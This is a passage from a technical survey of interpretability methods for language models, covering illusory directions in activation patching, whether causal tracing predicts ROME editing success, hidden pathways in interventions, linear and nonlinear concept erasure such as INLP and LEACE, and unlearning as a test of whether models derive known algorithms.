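Makelov and colleagues showed how alignment search can find a direction that works when patched even though the model doesn't normally use it. For a patch along a direction to work, the activation's value along it has to differ between the two prompts, and changing that value has to affect the output. A direction the model uses has both properties, but a search can also get them by adding two unrelated directions together. One, called *disconnected*, varies with the input but has no effect on later computation. The other, called *dormant*, could change the output but hardly varies on ordinary inputs. Patching along their sum uses the difference along the disconnected direction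 to push the activation along the dormant one.

For example, their toy network turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and computes its output as $0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$, which is just $x$. The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant and the third carries the signal. If we patch the third unit from a run on the input 5 into a run on the input 1, the hidden values become $(1, 0, 5)$ and the output is 5. If we instead patch along the sum of the first two units, scaled to length one, the hidden values become $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. Both patches produce exactly the output for the input 5, but the second patch leaves the third unit unchanged and gets its effect from the second unit, which is normally zero on every input.

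To find a real case, they returned to GPT-2 small and the task about Mary and John. They ran alignment search for the position of the names in the hidden activations of the MLP in layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to the task, and in the residual stream just after that layer. They measured the percentage of the logit difference between the right and wrong names that a patch removed. At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average, and above 100% the wrong name has the higher logit, which is the patch's intended effect.

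| What the patch replaces | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, patching the direction loses most of its effect when the disconnected part is removed, although that part can't affect the output by itself. Swapping the entire MLP activation even makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. In the residual stream, patching the full direction, only its connected part, or the entire activation has similar effects. Every direction there can affect some later component, so Makelov and colleagues counted as connected the part that can affect where the three name mover heads attend. The learned residual-stream direction also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which those heads' attention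 is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors.

Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, searched again, and found a direction with an even stronger effect on the model's behaviour. That effect can't reflect anything the MLP learned. They expect similar directions in most MLPs that sit between two components that communicate through the residual stream. Each MLP in GPT-2 small maps 3,072 hidden values to 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of its hidden dimensions have no effect on its output, and some of these will usually vary with the information in the residual stream. They therefore recommend searching in the residual stream, which all information at a token position has to pass through, and checking any direction with evidence other than its effect on the answer.

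### How serious is the illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed alignment search, disagree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They accept that this geometry is common but reject the word "illusion". They argue that such directions reflect how networks represent information, and that a good method should find them.

Wu and colleagues argue that the test in the second row of the table can reject a direction that everyone agrees is genuine. In the toy network, the third unit carries the signal, but part of its direction counts as disconnected because raising the third unit by 2 while lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. When they removed that part and patched from 5 into 1 again, the output was 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction seemed to lose 80% of its effect.

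This figure depends on patching with the shortened vector that remains. If we first rescale it to length one, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 again. But the illusory direction then also passes the test, because only one direction in this tiny network is connected to the output and both candidates reduce to it. We therefore can't use the toy network to judge how well the test works in a real MLP, where hundreds of directions are connected.

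Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the GPT-2 evidence. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, against 74.8% for the residual-stream direction. Wu and colleagues got similar results in their replication (4% and 70%), and they interpret the 4% as a failure to find anything. They also point out that a large percentage change in the logit difference can mean very little. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference roughly halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues reply to such objections that several components often contribute to one signal, so three components with effects this large would together change the answer.

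Neither side thinks that GPT-2 normally relies on the layer 8 MLP for the positions of the names. A researcher looking for a sizeable shift in the logits could have mistaken the MLP direction for a discovery, but requiring high interchange accuracy would have ruled it out. The practical disagreement is about how often researchers who set that requirement would be fooled.

Makelov and colleagues also learned directions in GPT-2 XL that changed single facts when patched, for example moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The effect vanished without the disconnected part. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts. With so little to fit, a search can easily find a direction that only means "give the other prompt's answer". This objection doesn't apply to the experiment on names, which was tested on new names, objects and sentence templates. Atticus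 Geiger, who helped to develop alignment search, co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

Researchers have also treated successful edits to a model's weights as evidence of where it stores a fact. They usually begin with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For example, one model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after "The Space Needle is in the city of". When the experimenter adds random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle", the probability drops to 0.001. The experimenter then restores the clean activations of a few neighbouring layers at one token position. If this recovers much of the probability, those layers supposedly store the fact. The ROME method rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one MLP layer, chosen using causal tracing.

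Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the editing method ROME works better at the layers where tracing locates a fact. They compared tracing results with editing success for 652 facts that the language model GPT-J knows. At layer 6, where ROME edits by default, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%.

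Part of the reason may be that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. An edit that succeeds at nearly every layer also can't confirm a tracing result, because its success doesn't show that the fact was stored at a particular layer. Hase and colleagues also tried an editing task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to restore the right answer to a noisy prompt. Tracing results then predicted success to some extent, although the choice of layer still mattered far more.

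The subspace illusion offers an explanation. Makelov and colleagues show that in a wide range of GPT-2 XL layers, a ROME edit does nearly the same thing as an intervention on a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention almost completely stopped working, with every score below 0.001. ROME can therefore activate a dormant pathway in a layer that plays no part in recalling the fact, which is fine if the goal is to change the model's output. So Hase and colleagues' result doesn't show that tracing was wrong about where the facts are, and they still consider tracing a reasonable way to locate them.

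### Searches that can fit any algorithm

Alignment search usually allows only linear transformations of the activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this restriction, and under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible transformation can match any network to any algorithm. The assumptions include that different inputs always lead to different hidden activations and, roughly, that the later layers can produce every possible output from some activation. The transformation can then identify the input from its activation, compute the algorithm's answer, and substitute an activation that leads to that answer, so the researcher attributes to the network a computation that the transformation performs.

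Sutter and colleagues confirmed this in language models with random weights, which can't do any task. With a flexible transformation, these models matched the algorithm for the Mary-and-John task with an interchange accuracy of 100%. So did the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task either. As training progressed, simpler transformations were enough for a perfect match, so the complexity of the transformation may itself be evidence of what a model has learned. But they know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

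The proof doesn't apply if the search is restricted to linear transformations, but this restriction assumes that the model encodes the relevant variables linearly, and some features of language models appear not to be encoded that way. A linear search doesn't guarantee a genuine result either, since Makelov and colleagues used one to find their direction in a randomised MLP. A good first check is to run the same search on a model with random weights. If interchange accuracy is equally high there, the trained model's interchange accuracy isn't evidence of anything the model learned.

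### When an unnatural state matters

A hybrid of two natural activations can be unnatural even if the swap itself is simple. Grant and colleagues prove this with a disc. Suppose that a model's activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius $r$ around a centre, and that a patch takes the horizontal coordinate from one activation and the vertical coordinate from another. Choose a source at the right edge, $(r, 0)$, and a target at the top edge, $(0, r)$. The patched activation is $(r, r)$, and its distance from the centre is

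$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41\,r,$$

so it lies outside the disc. Most patches between points near the centre would stay inside, but with enough pairs some will leave. Grant and colleagues extend the proof to many dimensions. Among convex regions, the only ones that no such patch can leave are boxes with sides parallel to the coordinate axes, in which every combination of allowed values is itself allowed.

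They then measured the problem in language models with three common methods. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations of two classes. Another method replaces activations with their reconstructions by a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximately rebuilds each activation from a small number of learned features. Boundless DAS is a version of alignment search that also learns how many dimensions to swap. For each method, they compared the altered activations with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far the points in one set would have to move to match the other. All three methods produced larger distances than a comparison between natural samples.

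Grant and colleagues don't conclude that this invalidates the methods, because an unnatural state can be harmless. The unnatural part may lie in directions that don't affect later layers, or later layers may use only the sign of a value, so that changing a natural 1 to a 3 makes no difference. They call the divergence *pernicious* when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs in that context but affects behaviour after the intervention.

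They built a small example with mean-difference patching. The network assigns an input to class A if the sum of three hidden units is above zero. The third unit is inactive on every natural input. Adding the average difference between the classes to two class B inputs moves both to class A, as intended. One input's score of 0.25 comes from the first unit, which some natural members of class A also activate. The other's score of 0.5 comes entirely from the third unit. The class assignments alone therefore don't show whether the patch worked through a pathway the network normally uses or through one that no natural input activates.

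A hidden pathway can also cause errors that the experiment misses. In an extended version of the network, a separate signal from the context can lead to a third answer, C. With natural activations, the network never answers C while this signal is below 1, but after the patch, a signal of 0.75 is enough. An experimenter who tested only contexts with weaker signals would not see the error.

Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. A hidden pathway may be acceptable if the claim is only that changing a direction is enough to control the answer, but it is a serious problem for the claim that the model normally computes the answer using that direction.

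Grant and colleagues reduce divergence by adding a penalty to the training objective of alignment search. For each patch, they average natural activations in which the variables already have the values the patch is meant to produce, then penalise the patched activation's distance from that average. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty lowered the divergence without reducing interchange accuracy. In an artificial classification task, training on a modified version of the penalty alone cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% either way. The learned directions also transferred better to classes that the search had not seen. However, the penalty shrinks both harmless and pernicious divergence, which Grant and colleagues had no general way to tell apart, and a small remaining divergence can still activate a hidden pathway.

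### Planting a wrong mechanism

Liu and Chen (2026, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*) made the problem testable by adding hidden pathways to real language models, so that they would know which interventions used those pathways. They worked with GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B on two tasks. In one, the model chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and in the other, between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

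Each planted unit responds to the activation $x$ in a later layer according to

$$a(x) = \max(0,\; u \cdot x - b),$$

where $u$ is a direction and the threshold $b$ is slightly above the highest reading along $u$ on any prompt in the benchmark. If that highest reading is 3.0 and the threshold is 3.2, the unit stays at zero on every prompt, but a patch that pushes the reading to 4.0 gives it a value of 0.8. Half of the units push towards one of the two answers, and the others push in random directions.

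Liu and Chen planted 24 units at a time, using four designs. *Silent* pathways write directly to the residual stream, *hijack* pathways drive one existing neuron, and *distributed* pathways drive 64. *In-range* pathways drive 128 neurons but keep each one within its natural range, so only the combination of values is unusual.

They ran about 1.4 million interventions in all, including full patches, mean-difference patches of varying strength and several forms of alignment search. They calculated the result of each with the planted pathways both on and off, and counted it as a wrong-mechanism success if it produced the intended answer only with the pathways on.

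The distance between a patched activation and natural ones does not reliably identify these wrong-mechanism successes. Liu and Chen scored such tests by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.20 and 0.62. On the pronoun task it scored below 0.5 for every model and design, so the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change to the activation can be enough for a planted pathway to change the decision, while the normal mechanism often needs a larger one. Treating small distances as suspicious instead wouldn't solve the problem, because the relationship disappeared or reversed when the Pythia models chose between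 "is" and "are".

Their own test looks at what happens after the patch. For every neuron they examine in later MLP layers, they record its range on natural prompts that lead to the same answer. They then repeat the patched run and force each neuron back into its range. The score is the part of the decision that disappears:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{logit difference lost by clamping}}{\text{typical logit difference on natural prompts}}.$$

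If the logit difference is 4 in the patched run and 1 in the clamped run, and 3 is typical, the score is (4 − 1) / 3 = 1. Harmless divergence scores zero because it leaves the neurons in later layers unchanged. A variant first moves each layer's whole pattern of activity towards similar natural patterns, which could in principle also correct unusual combinations.

| Test | Silent, hijack and distributed pathways | In-range pathways |
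|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Clamping each neuron to its range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Moving to similar natural patterns, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The clamping test works well for the first three designs, but Liu and Chen treat these as a sanity check because their pathways push individual neurons out of range, which is what the test detects. On pathways that keep neurons in range, simple clamping did well only for GPT-2 on "is" and "are". The variant was clearly better in both Pythia models, scoring 0.73 to 0.85, but was no better than guessing for Qwen2.5-7B on pronouns.

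The planted models also show that alignment search often uses a shortcut when one is available. On the pronoun task, with any of the three visible designs, 81–100% of its successes depended mostly on planted pathways. The share varied much more for "is" and "are", from almost none in GPT-2 to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and Chen then barred the search from using the direction it had learned on the unmodified model and the 32 directions along which the activations vary most. It still succeeded in 8–26% of pronoun cases, and most of those successes went through the planted pathways. High interchange accuracy is therefore weak evidence about the normal mechanism whenever a shortcut might exist.

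On the pronoun task with visible pathways, penalising unnatural activity in GPT-2's later layers during the search cut the share of successes that depended on those pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. With the restricted search, however, at least 92% of the remaining successes still used a planted pathway.

### What happens in unmodified models

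Planting pathways doesn't measure how often hidden pathways occur naturally, so Liu and Chen also ran the clamping test on the original models. They looked for successful interventions that scored above 1, which means the unusual activity supplies more than a typical natural decision. Among full patches, mean-difference patches and ordinary alignment search, at most 0.8% of successes scored above 1 in any model and task.

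In Pythia-6.9B, Liu and Chen made the test harder by restricting the search, excluding the most obvious direction and the direction of greatest variation. The restricted search still succeeded in 24–33% of cases, depending on the task, but none of its 2,232 successes scored above 1. This supports Wu and colleagues' view that the genuine signal is often spread over many directions, so a search that excludes the main one can still find the real mechanism.

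In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, 49 of 154 successes on "is" and "are" scored above 1 under the same restriction, as did 10 of 71 on pronouns. All came from interventions at the last token position in layer 20. Full patches and mean-difference patches there produced no scores above 1, and unrestricted alignment search produced 2 in 808. The unusual activity came from neurons that are active on natural prompts but were outside their normal range. Liu and Chen call these successes candidates because the true mechanism is unknown and clamping can trigger self-repair in later layers, which distorts the score. A researcher who found a second "honesty direction" in Qwen by excluding the first would still have good reason to check it with this test.

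The zeros for GPT-2 and Pythia don't rule out wrong mechanisms, because the test can miss them. In the models with planted pathways, the same cutoff caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes from the three visible designs but at most 2.6% of those from in-range pathways. The test also examines only MLP neurons at the last token position, so it can miss a pathway that runs through attention heads or other positions. For these tasks, the results are good evidence that ordinary patches in GPT-2 and Pythia don't work by driving individual MLP neurons out of range, but almost no evidence about whether they work through unusual combinations of normal values.

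## If a concept is erased and behaviour stays the same, was the concept unused?

Suppose a model predicts people's professions from short biographies, and researchers want to know whether it uses the person's gender. They transform the activations until a probe can no longer tell women's biographies from men's, and the model's predictions barely change. The model may never have used gender, it may have used some gender information that the erasure left in place, or a later layer may have recovered gender from the rest of the text.

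A drop in accuracy would be ambiguous too. Gender and profession are correlated, so an edit meant to remove gender may also remove some of the model's information about professions. Any large edit can also reduce the model's performance in general.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed this kind of experiment to find out which properties a model uses, rather than those a probe can detect. They studied BERT, a language model that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it. They removed each of six properties, such as a word's part of speech and whether a phrase starts at that word, using iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method of repeated probing and deletion described earlier. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

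INLP can delete a great deal. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, and erasing syntactic roles such as "subject" took 738 directions. Elazar and colleagues therefore added two controls:

- *Rank-matched random removal* deletes the same number of directions, chosen at random. If this does as much harm as the targeted erasure, the experiment gives no evidence that the model used the property.
- *Restoring the erased information* attaches a short vector encoding the correct label to each activation, then trains the output step to use it. If accuracy doesn't recover, the erasure must have removed something besides the property.

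When BERT could see the word it had to predict, it was right 94% of the time. Erasing coarse part of speech (12 classes, such as noun and verb) lowered this to 62%, compared with 90% for random removal, and restoring the labels raised it to 97%. Erasing information about where phrases start barely changed accuracy (94.0% to 94.2%), although a linear probe had detected phrase starts with 85% accuracy. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much erasure lowered BERT's accuracy.

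The null result for phrase starts is stronger than most because Elazar and colleagues erased information about them after BERT's last layer, so no later layer could rebuild it. Earlier layers may still use this information, since erasing it in the middle layers slightly lowered BERT's accuracy at guessing hidden words.

Both controls can miss the loss of a specific feature correlated with the erased property. Removing random directions is unlikely to remove that feature, and restoring the property's label can hide its loss. For example, knowing that someone is a woman helps a little in guessing her profession, so restoring the gender label may make up for some lost information about professions.

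### LEACE and its exact guarantee

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out what an eraser has to do to defeat linear probes. They proved that a concept is unreadable to linear predictors exactly when every class has the same average activation. Their method achieves this with the formula

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation. The matrix $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, $P$ keeps only the directions that covary with the concept, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. Of all affine transformations that make the class averages equal, this one changes the activations least in mean squared distance.

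For a concept with two classes, LEACE removes at most one direction. If the activations vary equally in all directions, LEACE mean-ablates the direction between the two class averages, setting every activation's component along it to the overall average. After LEACE was applied to BERT's representations of biographies, logistic regression could no longer predict gender from them, while accuracy on professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

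After LEACE erases a concept, no linear predictor of that concept can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, including the one used to train logistic regression. This guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear predictors, and it holds only for the distribution of activations on which the researcher fits LEACE.

### A property that linear probes can't see

Imagine a layer with two dimensions and four equally common kinds of biography:

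| Biography | Activation $(x_1, x_2)$ | $x_1 \times x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, nurse | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Man, nurse | (1, −1) | −1 |
| Woman, surgeon | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| Man, surgeon | (−1, 1) | −1 |

The average activation is (0, 0) for women and (0, 0) for men. LEACE therefore changes nothing, and logistic regression can do no better than say "50% woman" every time. But the product of the two numbers gives the gender perfectly. This is an exclusive-or pattern, in which the answer depends on whether two values agree. The next MLP block needs only two neurons to read it:

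$$\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2) + \max(0,\, -x_1 - x_2) = 2 \text{ for women and } 0 \text{ for men.}$$

Among nurses alone, even a linear probe can predict gender directly from $x_2$. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore distinguishes between guarding a concept across the whole dataset and guarding it within each class of the task.

A straight line can also cut off one of the four corners and so classify three of the four biographies correctly. This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers convex losses but not accuracy, and fitting a logistic regression would never produce that line. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* similarly points out that a linear score can have an above-chance AUROC even when the class averages are equal. Anyone claiming that a concept has been erased therefore has to specify the measure as well as the type of probe.

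It is less clear how often real models store information this way. Shi and colleagues explain that in toy models, two rarely active features can share one dimension. A simple nonlinear readout then recovers both almost perfectly, while a linear one leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. Belrose and colleagues are more optimistic about linear erasure, because interpretability research suggests that networks mostly encode features in linear subspaces.

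### When the probe learns a correlated feature

An erasure method that relies on a probe can also remove the wrong directions. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a linear probe may put weight on a correlated feature even when the concept's own features predict the label perfectly. This happens because training favours a wide margin between the classes, and using the correlated feature can widen it.

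Suppose the first coordinate of an activation encodes profession and the second encodes gender. A probe that isolated gender would use the direction (0, 1), but the trained probe uses (0.6, 0.8). Two people with the same profession are at (1, 2) and (1, −2). Their components along the probe's direction are 2.2 and −1, and subtracting these moves the two people to (−0.32, 0.24) and (1.6, −1.2). A classifier that uses only the sign of the first coordinate gave both people the same profession before the erasure, but now gives them different ones because of their gender.

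Kumar and colleagues tested concept erasure on classifiers that they had trained not to use the concept. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicted another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Erasing an unused concept should leave accuracy unchanged, but the erasure method INLP reduced the classifier to random guessing at every nonzero correlation they tried between negation and contradiction. In two Twitter datasets with the same design, accuracy fell below 60%. Stopping INLP early didn't solve the problem. In a synthetic dataset, a classifier was more sensitive to the concept when its accuracy began to drop than it had been before the erasure.

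Someone using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that these classifiers relied on the concept. Comparing the result with the effect of removing random directions wouldn't prevent the mistake, because INLP does remove something the classifiers use.

LEACE trains no probe, but correlations affect it too, because it has to make the class averages equal in every direction. If more women than men in the data are nurses, erasing gender also removes the resulting average difference along any direction that encodes being a nurse.

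### What changed when researchers repeated the experiment

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the BERT experiment for the three properties whose data they could obtain. They compared INLP with LEACE and with mean projection, which uses the class averages to choose one direction per class. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy after targeted removal and after random removal of equal rank, in that order. Without removal, accuracy was 94.1%.

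| Eraser | Syntactic role | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original experiment | 7.1% / 12.3% | 12.3% / 56.5% | 61.9% / 89.7% |
| INLP, repeated | 8.7% / 4.7% | 14.6% / 4.9% | 73.0% / 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% / 94.0% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 86.9% / 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% / 93.7% | 71.0% / 94.0% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

In the repeated INLP runs, random removal did more harm than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so those runs can't show that BERT used either one. Mean projection and LEACE delete 12 to 45 directions instead of hundreds. Removing that many random directions lowers accuracy by less than half a point, and with these methods all three properties matter to BERT's accuracy. Restoring the labels after either method brought accuracy above 96% in every case, compared with 87% for syntactic role after INLP. The figures come from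 single runs, though Dobrzeniecka and colleagues reported similar results when they repeated some of them.

The conclusion that BERT uses part of speech has therefore held up, but the effect is much smaller than it first appeared. For syntactic role, the estimated loss of accuracy shrank from 87 points to 7. In the harder task of guessing a hidden word, the original experiment could not settle whether BERT uses syntactic role, because accuracy was 4.7% after both targeted and random removal. With LEACE, accuracy was 48.2% after targeted removal and 56.5% after random removal, which supports the conclusion that BERT does use it.

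The exact size of the effect is still uncertain. Mean projection gives a loss of 14.6 points for syntactic role, twice the loss from LEACE, although both methods delete the same number of directions and their random controls are almost identical. LEACE changes the activations less, so its estimate probably includes less collateral damage.

Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment separately at each layer of BERT. Erasing part of speech did the most harm at layer 11 with LEACE and at layer 6 with INLP. Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest effect at layer 11, after subtracting the effect of random removal, so the layer 11 result holds despite the change of method.

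### Checking for copies

Researchers still commonly ablate only the direction that a probe has learned, which is a much weaker test than erasure. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) explains why with a layer that stores the same value twice, as $(y, y)$. If the probe reads the first copy, deleting its direction leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read the second copy. The layer still holds the information, but performance collapses if the model reads the first copy and stays the same if the model reads the second.

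Jiang tested small networks on tasks that require tracking a state, such as whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. In one network trained on this task, a probe had an accuracy of 0.987 before Jiang ablated a single direction, and a new probe had 0.988 afterwards. On two such tasks, this ablation reduced the networks' performance by at most 4.9%, so the representation looked unused. Jiang then removed the whole subspace found by INLP, which eliminated 78–98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of network and task. Removing random subspaces of the same size eliminated at most 3.9%.

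Removing a random subspace of the same rank becomes a less informative control as the erased subspace approaches the size of the layer. On a task about nested brackets, INLP removed 100 of 128 dimensions, and removing 100 random ones reduced performance by 31–64%. Jiang therefore also compared INLP with random removal at 32 dimensions, where random removal did almost no damage in three of the five networks.

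If behaviour stays the same after INLP, a new probe is still needed to check whether the concept was erased. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tried to erase information about whether a statement is correct from five language models. AUROC was still between 0.58 and 0.75 after 32 rounds of INLP, but about 0.5 (chance level) with RLACE, which optimises the eraser against an adversarial linear classifier. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) recommends using separate validation probes to measure both completeness (how fully the intervention changed the target) and selectivity (how little it changed other properties).

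One of Jiang's runs comes close to a convincing null result. INLP had to remove 23 directions to bring a new probe's score down to 0.514, where chance is 0.5, and removing them did not hurt the network's performance. But a nonlinear copy of the concept could still have survived.

### Checking later layers

Elazar and colleagues also trained new probes on the layers after an erasure. When they removed coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, later probes were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than normal. After erasures in the second half of the network, the gap was 17 to 46 points. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a measure of spatial extent and found a faster recovery. One attention step later, a linear probe explained 90.9% of the measure's variance, compared with 91.2% without the erasure. The probes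 can't show whether the model recomputed the original representation or formed a different one.

If the model recovers an erased concept, that concept is available to it again, so unchanged behaviour is weak evidence that the model doesn't need it. This differs from self-repair after an ablation, which does not restore the concept itself.

Belrose and colleagues tried to prevent recovery of the erased concept by applying LEACE at every layer, which they call concept scrubbing. They fitted each eraser on activations that had already passed through the earlier erasers, because each erasure changes what later layers receive. Scrubbing part of speech from LLaMA 7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.69. SAL, an older eraser, raised the loss to 3.24, so a study that used only SAL would have overestimated the effect.

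LEACE may also overestimate how much a model uses a concept. Scrubbing Pythia 12B gave a loss of 3.20, but predicting each token from its overall frequency alone gives 2.66. Losing information can't by itself raise the loss above that level, so some of the loss must come from later layers processing the edited activations incorrectly.

*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) included a positive control for erasure across many layers. It studied the unintended influence of a persona in the prompt on a model's answers. It erased four directions associated with the persona at every position from the question to the answer, in every layer of roughly the last third of the network. In all five models, this removed 97–103% as much influence as replacing the whole activation did. Showing that an erasure works this well on a known effect makes a null result elsewhere more credible.

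### Nonlinear erasure

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear probe without damaging other information, unless the researcher knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the activations could contain the concept in encrypted form.

Researchers have made progress on less extreme cases. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) trained nonlinear probes on BERT representations after applying earlier erasers. Even with the best of those erasers, the probes could still predict gender or race at 8 to 14 points above chance. Their own method, Obliviator, reduced probe accuracy to about chance by gradually minimising a measure of nonlinear dependence.

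The amount of other information lost when a concept is erased depends heavily on the method. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, trained a network to compress each activation into a code that is independent of gender but, together with the gender label, is enough to reconstruct the activation. At about 56% gender accuracy, which is close to chance, a new classifier could still predict profession from the code with 74% accuracy. At the same level of gender accuracy, profession accuracy under Obliviator was 56% or 61%, depending on whether it had used profession labels. At least 13 points of the loss under Obliviator were therefore avoidable. The proof that the code loses only gender assumes perfect reconstruction and that gender is independent of everything else in the activation. The second assumption is false when gender and profession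 are correlated.

Most of these tests measure what new classifiers can detect in edited representations. To find out what the original model uses, researchers have to put the edited activations back into it. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) points out that Obliviator's output may have the wrong number of dimensions for this. The *MANCE* method keeps the number of dimensions the same and takes small steps that stay close to natural activations. It retrains its nonlinear probe every eight rounds because a new probe can find information the old one missed. Across 119 settings in text and images, the method generally removed more of the concept for the same damage to other information.

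Simai and colleagues can turn their code back into an activation of the right size only by supplying a gender, so the model receives an activation with a chosen gender instead of one with no gender. The underlying problem is that some concepts have no "absent" value. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for concept-based explanations, uses LEACE to estimate the effect of medical symptoms, which a patient can lack. It doesn't use LEACE for gender or occupation, because erasing them is ill-defined. For such concepts, it is clearer to change one value to another and measure how the model's answer changes.

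## Can unlearning test what a model knows or relies on?

Unlike gender, knowledge of a fact has an "absent" value, which is the state of a model that never read the fact. Unlearning tries to imitate that state. If the imitation were good, researchers could remove a piece of knowledge and see what the model can still do, which would help show whether it had been reasoning or remembering.

An unlearned model tends to differ in two opposite ways from one that never learned the fact. The knowledge often stays in the weights, where the model can still use it. The training may also teach the model to avoid the answer, so that it does worse than if it had never learned the fact.

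### Forgetting a result and deriving it again

When a language model proves a known theorem, it may have worked out the proof or remembered it from its training data. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes a way to tell which. The researcher picks a result, such as the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, a fast method for finding a phrase in a text. The model is then made to unlearn the algorithm along with its "forget-closure", which includes paraphrases, supporting lemmas and chains of reasoning that lead to it. Next, the model has to produce a working algorithm from basic tools, and hidden tests check it. The paper reports no experiments.

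Yang counts success as evidence that the model can construct knowledge. But a model that still remembers part of the algorithm may pass without inventing anything. If unlearning makes the model worse at programming, the model may fail even though the intact version could have invented the algorithm. Yang therefore recommends checking for leftover knowledge and testing the model on unrelated benchmarks.

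If the forget-closure is too narrow, the model can reconstruct the result from what is left, but if it is too wide, the model also loses ideas that a human inventor would have had. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and Khatua, 2026) found a similar trade-off in choosing which training passages to use to make models stop reciting songs and books. Choosing passages by shared words or exact matches often suppressed recitation only weakly. A selection method designed with the evaluation in mind suppressed it almost completely but damaged other content.

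Checking that the model had memorised the result before unlearning is also worthwhile, since it may have been reasoning its way to the result instead. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) found that a model's average loss was 0.24 on benchmark samples from its training data and 3.88 on papers published later, which is good evidence that the model had seen the benchmark material.

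In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a version of Yang's test with 20 algorithms and three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. To make a model unlearn an algorithm, they rewarded it for readable answers that didn't reveal the algorithm. They then gave the model programming problems with time limits that required an efficient method, and let it run code and revise failed attempts. Nine of the 20 algorithms, including KMP, were not recovered by any model without hints. The table shows how often one model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, succeeded after unlearning.

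| Algorithm | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra (shortest paths) | 55.5% | 70.3% | 85.9% |
| KMP (text search) | 0% | 15.6% | 56.2% |
| Strassen (matrix multiplication) | 0% | 0% | 25.0% |
| Hierholzer (routes that use every link once) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% |

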